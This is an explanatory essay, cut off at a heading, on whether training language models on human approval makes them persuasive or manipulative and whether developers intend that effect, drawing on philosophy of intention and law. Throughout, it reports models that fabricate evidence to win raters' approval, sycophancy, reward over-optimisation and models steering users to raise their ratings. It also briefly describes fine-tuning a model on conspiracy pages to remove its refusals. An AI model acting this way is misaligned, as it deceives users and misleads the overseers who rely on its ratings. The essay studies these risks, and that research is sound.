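# Persuasive and manipulative skill from training on human approval: intended, foreseen or unforeseen?

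## How training on approval could teach a model to persuade

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Further training then relies heavily on people's judgements of their answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. RLHF did much to make chatbots helpful and pleasant to use, but it rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are right.

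In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired people to check a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. Both before and after RLHF, the model chose the wrong one of two options, that publishers would end up with more money. Before RLHF, it defended this choice with a muddled paragraph about subscriptions. After RLHF, it produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and gains of billions a year to the British and American economies. The model had made up the statistical evidence, though nobody had asked it to. The person checking the answer wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." How often ordinary training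 leads to answers like this is disputed.

### How RLHF works

After its first stage of training, a language model does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one such model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with the name, then continued with text about Florida politics, gambling law and the calendar. RLHF starts by turning such a model into one that answers questions.

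*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the procedure that became standard. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and hired 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the questions or instructions a user types), and the model learned to imitate these answers. Next the model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs only a number estimating how much people would like a given answer. Finally, the original model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a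 penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

No contractor labelled anything in that last stage. The reward model stood in for them.

The comparisons also teach something different from the written examples, which give the model particular answers to copy. A comparison shows only that one answer was judged better than another, not why. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the best of those on offer, all of which may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues described their method as fitting a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and did not present those preferences as "human values" in general.

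Developers of commercial systems now rarely run this procedure only once. They keep updating the comparisons and the reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some replace human judges with AI judges, which are cheaper but can have their own biases. Developers also now do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, where a persuasive wrong answer earns no reward. The worry about persuasion therefore applies mainly to questions that a computer can't check, which include most requests for advice and nearly all political questions.

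It also matters who rates the answers. Annotator feedback comes from people the developer pays to judge answers, while user feedback comes from people who use the product, typically as a thumbs up or thumbs down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that user feedback appeals to companies because it costs nothing, tracks satisfaction with the product, and lets them tailor a model to individuals. But users are rating answers about their own lives and opinions.

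### Correctness, approval and score

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. R* is what developers actually want, which for a factual question is a correct answer. Establishing correctness can take several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. R^human is what people approve when they judge answers individually and under a time limit. R^train is the score from a reward model, which automatically imitates those human judgments. Training directly optimizes only R^train.

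Errors in the reward model can make its score differ from human approval. Lambert describes models that learned to repeat rare fragments of words because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores. This kind of failure is a nuisance, but anyone who reads the output can see it.

Human error can lead people to approve incorrect answers, and reading the output is less of a safeguard here. People checking answers take shortcuts, miss subtle mistakes, and tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their judgments is likely to score such answers highly too, so training that raises the score may also raise human approval while correctness stays the same. Wen and colleagues add that developers who spot-check the result are also human, and may see an improvement that isn't there.

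### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question about a long document: a right answer, a wrong answer, and a wrong answer backed by a made-up quotation. Raters in a hurry compare them in pairs. Out of 100 raters, 73 prefer the right answer to the plain wrong one, but 73 also prefer the wrong answer with the quotation to the right one.

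A reward model turns such preferences into scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A preference of 73% corresponds to a one-point gap in score. Only gaps matter, so we can set the plain right answer's score to 0. The plain wrong answer then scores −1 and the persuasive wrong answer scores +1.

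Reinforcement learning now shifts the model towards high scores. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Say the model starts out giving the plain right answer 60% of the time, the plain wrong one 30% and the persuasive wrong one 10%. With β = 1, the three answers get weights of 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, 0.30 × 0.37 = 0.11 and 0.10 × 2.72 = 0.27. Dividing each by their total, 0.98, gives the new probabilities. The table does the same for other values of β, with percentages rounded.

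| Training pressure (β) | Plain wrong | Plain right | Persuasive wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 60% | 10% | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 63% | 17% | −0.02 |
| 1 | 11% | 61% | 28% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 3% | 43% | 54% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1% | 23% | 77% | 0.76 |

The average score rises throughout. The share of right answers rises slightly at first, because training eliminates the plain wrong answer, and then collapses. A developer watching only the score would see steady progress. Lambert calls this pattern over-optimization and connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

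This result depends on the made-up quotation persuading the raters. Had 73 in 100 of them preferred the plain right answer, the quotation would have scored −1, and at β = 2 the same formula would have raised the share of right answers to 92%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, in an idealised setting, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour tends to go with high scores (strictly, with high values of e^(β × score)) among the starting model's answers. If the starting model never invented quotations, training would have none to amplify. In practice, which behaviour the reward favours varies from prompt to prompt. When Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a false answer, agreeing with the user outscored correcting them on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward favoured the correction on most of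 them.

### Four skills that go by one name

"Persuasive" can describe several different abilities in a model, and evidence about one of them is often taken as evidence about the rest.

The mildest form is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear to please them. Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly, as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when the facts or sound judgement go against it. They cite earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that this preference is stronger when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because the belief is then the rater's own. A sycophantic model doesn't need to be able to change minds, since it leaves users believing what they already believed,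 perhaps more firmly.

Making a bad answer look good changes only the reader's belief about whether that answer is good. The training behind the open-access example did not favour a particular view of publishers' finances. It would have rewarded any conclusion equally if the argument for it looked sound. Similarly, Wen and colleagues describe faulty programs that passed the simple tests a checker would think to write and were also harder to read, so the checker had to rely on those tests.

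A model might also raise its ratings by changing the person who gives them. Williams and colleagues built simulated conversations in which a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If the simulated user goes ahead, they enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so encouraging them raises the model's ratings a few messages later. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and the effect does require the person to change before giving the ratings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make the related point that a system which recommends videos or posts cannot get anyone addicted in a single step. A model has much more opportunity to change a user who comes back every day than a contractor who compares two answers and moves on.

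Another skill is arguing for any assigned position. The people being persuaded may not know that a model is involved. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) gives the example of a person who takes a campaign text word for word from a model and uses it to persuade someone else to vote for a certain party. Influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shape public opinion or behaviour, need this skill. Their readers do not rate the model's outputs, so no reward model is trained on their reactions. Sycophancy is of limited use in these operations, because agreeing with people who hold the opposite view does not change their minds.

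Some skill at assigned advocacy plausibly carries over from the other three. Consistent arguments and convincing-looking evidence are useful for writing propaganda as well as for defending a wrong answer. RLHF also makes models better at following instructions, which can include requests for party leaflets.

The skill may, however, largely predate RLHF. Carroll and colleagues note that models seem to learn persuasive and manipulative writing by imitating text from the internet. Lambert thinks lighter forms of post-training (the training after the initial word-prediction phase) mostly draw out abilities a model already has. If that is true of persuasion, RLHF makes an existing skill easier to elicit and adds less to it than the worked example might suggest.

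In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that Wen and colleagues showed how much standard RLHF on annotators' ratings makes models act on it. Whether approval training builds the skill that influence operations need is therefore an empirical question.

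### Persuasion, manipulation and intent

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use "persuasion" to cover influence on a belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist. It includes both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to shape what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and in ways likely to damage the quality or independence of their decisions. Deception is a kind of manipulation that leaves the listener with a false belief.

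They concede that the line is hard to draw in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Rational persuasion can also do harm, for instance when someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy.

This definition is based on an output's likely effects and doesn't require intent. By that standard, the invented statistics about open access are manipulative whether or not anyone wanted them to mislead. But El-Sayed and colleagues also quote an older definition, from Daniel Susser (one of their co-authors) and others, in which manipulation means influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly". By that definition, the same answer counts as manipulation only if there was an intention behind it, and it is far from obvious whose intention that would be.

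Other definitions fall in between. Carroll and colleagues report one, from the philosopher Marcia Baron, that requires only an aim and recklessness about how to reach it. They see drawbacks both in requiring intent and in leaving it out. Researchers have no agreed method for detecting intent in a machine, but without that requirement, a single misleading answer that a model produces by chance may count as manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, keep intent in their account to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. They use "intent" to mean something like planning towards an objective, without claiming that the system thinks as a person does.

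*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several sources from which we might attribute intention to an AI: its designers, the product's purpose, the user, or the effects that someone could have foreseen. The last is close to the legal idea of negligence, and it can point to fault even when the designers did not intend those effects.

If training on approval makes a model better at persuading or manipulating people, do developers intend that result, foresee it without aiming at it, or fail to foresee it? And what do they owe when others use the skill in influence operations? The answers depend partly on whether approval training produces the skill at all.

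## What it takes to intend an effect of training

Suppose a company puts a thumbs-up button under its chatbot's answers and trains the model to give more of the answers that earn a thumbs-up. Suppose the training makes the model more helpful, and also makes it better at persuading people, because users often press the button when an answer has convinced them, whether or not the answer is right. The company could have had any of five attitudes to this second effect.

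| Grade | The company's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Intended as an end | It wants users persuaded, for its own sake |
| Intended as a means | It wants users persuaded because persuaded users keep paying |
| Foreseen | It expects a more persuasive model but is only after helpful answers |
| Foreseeable but unforeseen | It never thought of the effect, though a competent developer would have |
| Unforeseeable | Nobody in its position could have expected the effect |

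Arguments about ordinary chatbots are mostly about whether the persuasion was a means or only a foreseen effect. Many people think it is worse to use harm as a means than to accept it as a side effect, and some laws punish only what a person intended.

### Double effect

The principle of double effect, the best-known statement of that moral view, holds that someone may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologica*. Augustine had held that private self-defence always came from excessive self-love. Aquinas answered, "Nothing hinders one act from having two effects, only one of which is intended". A man who kills an attacker may have intended only to save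 his own life. But he acts unlawfully if he uses more violence than he needs, even if his intention is good.

Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the good effect does not come about by means of the bad one;
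4. there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Training on thumbs-up ratings is harmless enough in itself. Whether its good effect comes about by means of the bad one, the model's skill at persuasion and manipulation, depends on what we take the good effect to be. If it is accurate advice, persuasion adds nothing to it and may interfere with it. If it is user satisfaction, and the model produces that satisfaction by persuading users, the company gets the good effect through the bad one.

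The principle doesn't excuse every harm that is merely foreseen, though people often read it that way. A doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying he only meant to relieve the pain. The encyclopedia entry also adopts a point from Michael Walzer's work on war, that people who cause harm as a side effect must try to reduce it, even if that requires some sacrifice. For our company, that could mean accepting a lower approval rate or paying experts to check answers. The principle also permits some harms used as a means, such as amputating a limb to save a life. It matters mainly for manipulation, because a model that changes people's minds with good evidence usually does no harm that needs excusing.

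### Imagining the effect away

A common test of whether someone intended an effect is to suppose that the effect would not have happened. *Intention and Genocide* (Kamm, 2025) gives a careful version, in which the agent intended the effect if its absence would have given them any reason to drop the act or switch to another. Asking only whether the agent would have gone ahead anyway is too crude, because someone with two aims may go ahead for the sake of one even if the other can't be achieved. Kamm imagines a state that expects a raid on enemy combatants to kill civilians too, and then learns that it won't. If the state now has a reason to prefer another target that is no more useful militarily but has civilians nearby, it intended to harm civilians.

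Suppose our company learned before training that the model would become as helpful as expected but no more persuasive than before. If the company only wants helpful answers, it would have no reason to change its plans and might be relieved. This is the strongest point in the developers' favour.

A company's willingness to remove persuasion from a model depends on what else would be lost with it. If persuasion led to some of the thumbs-ups, the approval rate will be lower without it. A company that launches models based on their approval rates then has a reason to hesitate.

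Kamm would not take that hesitation as proof of intention. She describes bombers who destroy a military facility, knowing that the raid will also kill civilians and that the local community will be too deep in grief to rebuild quickly. Without the deaths the raid would be pointless, and they would call it off. Kamm still holds that they bomb *because* people will die, not *in order to* kill them. To separate the two, she supposes that the raid destroys the facility but the civilians survive. If the bombers would not then take a further step to kill them, even one that was easy, safe and undetectable, she concludes that they never intended the deaths.

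Suppose a company adds a filter that removes invented evidence from its model's answers, and the approval rate drops by two points while helpfulness stays the same. If the company keeps the filter and accepts the drop, it has a good claim that it never intended the persuasion. If it removes the filter to regain the two points, it is using persuasion as a means, whatever it thought it was doing before.

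Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, test for intention by imagining that the outcome was guaranteed. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to bring the outcome about. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. The car's destruction was a side effect, since he would still have wanted the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

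By this standard the company intends helpfulness, because it wouldn't need to train a model that was going to be helpful anyway. It doesn't intend persuasion, because a model guaranteed to be persuasive would still need training to be helpful. Whether it intends approval depends on why it wants approval. Suppose users would press thumbs-up whatever the model wrote. A company that uses thumbs-ups to find out which answers help would still want a better model, and would need another signal. A company that wants the thumbs-ups themselves, perhaps because happy users stay, could stop training. So developers who say they value approval only as a sign of helpfulness are making a claim about their business as well as their training method.

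### Planning for the effect

The philosopher Michael Bratman focuses instead on the role an effect plays in someone's plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he thinks of intentions as commitments that guide conduct and further planning. Someone who intends an end has to work out how to achieve it, and can't consistently adopt other plans that would prevent it.

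Bratman illustrates the difference between intending and foreseeing an effect with two pilots, whom Di Nucci discusses at length in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrify the population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant and knows that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about their deaths and decided that the military gain outweighs them. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full, and must reject any troop movement that would prompt an evacuation. If the children move, he has to follow them. Strategic Bomber does none of this, and if the children leave, he still bombs the plant.

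Our company plainly intends approval in this sense. Its staff set targets for the thumbs-up rate, look for ways to raise it, and investigate when it falls. They are much less likely to do the same for persuasion. In an ordinary company, nobody tracks how often the chatbot changes users' minds, or rejects a fact-checking feature because it would make the model less convincing.

However, developers leave much of the adjusting to an algorithm. If users become harder to convince, further training makes whichever answers still convince them more common. The training process adjusts to what persuades people, much as Terror Bomber keeps track of the children he plans to kill, but nobody at the company plans for it. Bratman's test is about planning, so strictly the staff don't intend the effect. I doubt many critics would be satisfied with that if the staff knew the algorithm was likely to find persuasive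 answers.

Di Nucci doubts that the contrast between the pilots matters so much. Bratman concedes that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school too if that had been his only option, so the two men may differ only in the options they had. Similarly, the only reason a company never planned for persuasion may be that the algorithm produced it anyway.

### What the law counts as intention

Lawyers have often stretched the word "intention" to cover foreseen harms. Jeremy Bentham called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped move the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person merely saw that it was likely. His example was the death of King William II of England on a hunt. If Sir Walter Tyrrel shot at a stag and saw that he was likely to hit the king, the killing was obliquely intentional. By that standard, a company that thinks its training will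 probably make a model more persuasive obliquely intends that effect.

English murder law is stricter. Under the House of Lords' 1998 decision in *R v Woollin*, if a defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure anyone, a jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised it. Lawyers still argue about whether such foresight *is* intention or only allows the jury to find it. Few developers would meet this standard for persuasive skill, because the evidence that approval training produces it is mixed. A developer who had seen the skill appear in several earlier models would come closer.

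The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, largely avoids the argument by using four grades of fault. None of this makes approval training a crime, but the grades are useful for sorting states of mind:

- **Purpose:** causing the result is the person's conscious object. An internal memo asks for answers that users will find harder to resist.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain. Every earlier model trained on thumbs-ups became more manipulative, and the company trains another in the same way.
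- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A researcher warns about manipulation, and the company goes ahead without checking.
- **Negligence:** the person should have been aware of such a risk. Nobody at the company raised it, and somebody should have.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Whether a risk was "unjustifiable" depends partly on what the company stood to achieve by taking it, so the question of proportion from double effect applies here too.

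Developers can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote that models trained with RLHF, without other constraints, probably have an incentive to win raters' approval by any means, including manipulation. That warning fell well short of proof that models would act on the incentive, so it is better evidence that developers were reckless or negligent than that they knew models would manipulate people.

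Under the Code, a person can count as knowing an existing fact if they are aware of a high probability of it, unless they actually believe otherwise. A company that strongly suspects its current chatbot of manipulating users therefore can't avoid counting as knowing this just by declining to test the chatbot. The Code also recognises conditional purposes, so "persuade them, if that's what it takes" is still a purpose, although someone at the company would have to hold it consciously.

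### The problem of closeness

One can argue that the company intended the persuasive skill because it chose to reward approval, and persuasion is one way to win approval. It had no direct way to reward helpfulness. Developers can reply that they wanted approval only as a sign of helpfulness and would gladly do without the persuasive skill, and the training run is consistent with both accounts.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber needs civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would work just as well if they were hiding safely in deep shelters. Philippa Foot imagined cave explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the entrance, who blow him up and say they meant only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. If a narrow enough description of someone's aim can always turn a harm into a side effect, the distinction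 between intended and foreseen harm is worthless.

*Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a case that resembles approval training. A man resolves to kill the first mammal he sees at the zoo, and the first one he sees is a human being, as he knows. He shoots because his target is a mammal, and the fact that it is human doesn't help explain what he does. If we intend only what we hope to bring about, and only where that hope helps explain the action, he didn't intend to kill a human, though few people would excuse him on these grounds. Similarly, the company reinforces a persuasive answer because it won approval, and would have reinforced a dull one that won as much.

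One response, which Foot considered, is that some effects are too close to the aim to count as separate from it. For example, someone who intends to blow a man to pieces can't merely foresee his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear answer has emerged on how close an effect must be to count as part of the aim.

Still, closeness helps sort the different meanings of "persuasion". A thumbs-up is more or less a user's report that an answer seems good, so a company can't sensibly claim to want the thumbs-up while merely foreseeing that users will think the answer good. Getting users to think well of a *wrong* answer is further from the thumbs-up, since a thumbs-up requires it only when the answer is wrong. Skill at writing political leaflets is further still, since most thumbs-ups don't depend on it.

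Warren Quinn asked whether an agent deliberately involves people in something because involving them serves the agent's purpose, rather than whether the agent intends the harm itself. If people are harmed through that involvement, he thought, the harm needs a stronger justification than a comparable side effect would, though it may still be permissible. Approval training involves raters and users in this way because it works through their reactions, so on Quinn's view misleading them needs a stronger justification even if nobody wanted them misled. But strangers who later read propaganda written with the model had no part in the training, and the harm to them also depends on another person's choice.

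A drawback of Quinn's approach is that it counts harms as direct in some cases that defenders of double effect wanted to excuse, such as that of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Shelly Kagan observed that if someone else pushed the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm to him.

A company that weighs the risk of manipulation against the benefits of training seems to choose the whole package, and people normally intend what they choose, so the company seems to intend the manipulation too. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, compares two ways to avoid this conclusion. Gilbert Harman denied that we decide on whole packages, which Rozeboom thinks gives up the compelling idea that a decision is the conclusion of deliberation. Bratman denied that we must intend everything we decide on. Something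 like Bratman's answer seems right for developers, because otherwise a company that thought hard about manipulation would intend it, while one that never considered it would not.

Kamm argues that intention may matter less than this suggests. She imagines a bombing that a country's defence requires and that would cause only proportionate civilian deaths. The soldiers are too lazy to carry it out until they realise that it will also destroy part of an ethnic group they want to eliminate. Their intention is appalling, but in her view the bombing is still permissible, because the reasons that justify it exist whether or not the soldiers act on them. Bad intentions can still count against the people who have them, and may make a wrong act worse. Applying her argument to training means asking whether the gain in helpfulness was worth the manipulation, and whether the company could have had that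 gain without it.

### Why bad side effects look intentional

People's judgements about intention also depend on whether they like the result. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories. In some participants' version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants profit, and the programme harms the environment. The rest read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

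Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the others said that he had helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 people, used a story about a lieutenant who sent soldiers up a hill without caring what happened to them. When this moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said that he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 30% said that he had done so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

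The chatbot company is in a similar position to the chairman. If its model manipulates users, many people will probably say the company manipulated them intentionally. They would be slower to give the company credit if the same training made users better at spotting weak arguments. This is a problem for double effect, which uses intention to explain why some harms are worse than others. If people call a harm intended because they already condemn it, the intention can't explain why they condemn it.

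But Knobe's participants were not necessarily confused, since doing something intentionally may not require intending it. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man paid to pump water into a house, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version he keeps pumping after realising that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor wants to. Knobe's chairman also knows that the harm will happen and doesn't care. Developers are often unsure whether their training will cause manipulation, and many of them do care, so we can't assume that Knobe's percentages apply to them.

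### The engineer, the company and the model

So far this section has treated the company as if it had a single mind. In practice, the engineer who writes the training code may want only a more useful chatbot, while a product manager may want users to come back. A researcher on another team may be the only person who expects manipulation. Perhaps no one both foresees the effect and has the power to stop it.

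The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" to include corporations where relevant, so its grades of fault can apply to companies. That definition doesn't settle whose state of mind counts as the company's. English courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind", someone senior enough to stand for the company. American federal courts have been more willing to attribute to a company what its employees do and know in the course of their jobs, so the researcher's worry is more likely to count against the company under the American approach.

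Outsiders can also look at how an organisation makes decisions. Kamm suggests two kinds of evidence about a state's intentions, and both would work for a company. One is a pattern of choices. If a company repeatedly chose more manipulative models over less manipulative ones that were equally helpful, it would be hard to believe that the manipulation was incidental. The other is a record of the reasons people gave. If someone in a launch meeting objected that a model wasn't persuasive enough, that would be evidence of intention even if the company launched it anyway for other reasons.

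Bratman's test works fairly well for companies because they write their plans down. If a company requires a high approval rate before launch but doesn't require experts to check accuracy, its plan is to win approval, regardless of what its engineers hope.

The model itself could also intend the effect, though this is a stranger idea. Carroll and colleagues distinguish an incentive from an intent. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward in training, even if the system never learns to do it. They say that it has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

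Ward and colleagues offer something more precise. For an action the agent took and an alternative it could have taken, their condition is roughly

expected reward of the action ≤ expected reward of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as the action would have made it

They fix as few outcomes, in as few situations, as will make this true. That keeps side effects out.

Suppose a model gets one point for each thumbs-up, and ten users will press the button only if an answer convinces them. A persuasive wrong answer would convince eight of them, and a plain right answer would convince five of those eight. If the other three were going to be convinced whichever answer the model gave, the plain answer would also earn eight points, and the persuasive one would lose its advantage. On this definition, the model therefore intends to convince those three, but not the five whom the plain answer would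 have convinced anyway. If some users also go on to vote differently, that is a side effect, because the model earns no points for how they vote.

A side effect for the developers can therefore be a means for the model. Users' mistaken beliefs did not serve the company's goal of giving helpful answers, but they would help a model whose goal was to get thumbs-ups.

This assumes that the model is pursuing thumbs-ups. Since nobody can directly observe a model's goals, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the model acts differently. They tried it on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. When they told it to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned bananas unprompted but carried on when the user said "apple" instead, which suggests that it had intended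 to get the user to say "banana".

Another trial shows that the test's results can be hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. Alternatively, the extra sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. They also acknowledge that their method assumes an agent adapts reliably to its circumstances, and that it's unclear how far language models do so.

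A model can also learn a habit that once earned rewards without pursuing the reward itself. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on a video game called CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the program kept running to the right, so it had never intended to get the coin. A chatbot trained on thumbs-ups might similarly have learned to sound confident without aiming to win anyone's approval. Researchers could test this by telling it that the user's rating is already fixed. If it remained just as persuasive, that would be evidence that it doesn't intend to win the rating, though the users it misleads would be no better off. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making a system safe, whatever intent we ascribe to it.

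## Models trained on purpose to change minds

Some researchers train models specifically to change people's minds. Their experiments are a useful baseline because the persuasion is clearly intended, whereas the makers of an ordinary chatbot can say they never wanted it. That leaves the training's other effects to classify as intended, foreseen or unforeseen, especially the false claims that tend to come with the persuasion.

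### What persuasion training adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The treatment group then talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

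The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The other used a reward model, as RLHF does, but this one estimated how far a reply would shift people's opinion instead of how much they would like it. Its estimates were based on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model selected the one with the highest estimate, which made the conversation more persuasive without changing the chatbot itself.

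Selecting replies this way added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. Imitation added 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The persuasive effect of the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts resembled each other and left the reward model less to choose from.

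Models were also more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. They moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Post-training increased persuasion by at most 51%, and tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point.

The study also compared two commercial versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version by 8.6. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training of the same underlying model. So a developer's routine updates can add more persuasive power than a research team's deliberate efforts. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what that training involved, and the comparison can't show whether human approval contributed.

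Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite about which method works. They started with a small Llama model that had already lost much of its tendency to refuse requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which made it compliant. Next they trained it to imitate arguments from a collection published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better of two answers without a separate reward model. They treated the argument that had changed its readers' views more as the better one.

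The 835 American participants read short texts on ten political issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and gave their opinions before and after reading each one. All the models' texts were personalised.

| What participants read | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same model after imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
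| The same model after preference optimisation as well | 0.185 |

Imitation produced a gain of 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary), and preference optimisation added only 0.03. As Dalmiere and colleagues point out, failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. A rough calculation from their averages puts the true gain from preference optimisation between −0.05 and +0.06 on the scale in the table, and the upper end is more than three-quarters of the gain from imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study. The result for GPT-4 is also odd, because Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that a single message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points out of 100.

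The d = 0.03 is weak evidence about whether training on approval makes models persuasive, because the preference pairs recorded how far each argument had moved its readers, and nobody was asked which argument they liked. A flattering answer may win a thumbs-up without changing any opinion, and an argument can persuade readers who resent it. The pairs also came from the same collection that the model had just been trained to imitate, so it may have had little left to learn from them. And the model learned from a fixed set of arguments, whereas in standard RLHF a model writes new answers and can find tactics that no example contained.

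The studies' results on imitation probably differ because their models had different starting points. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation and were instructed to persuade, so examples of good persuasion added little. Such examples were more useful to a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites.

### More claims, and more false ones

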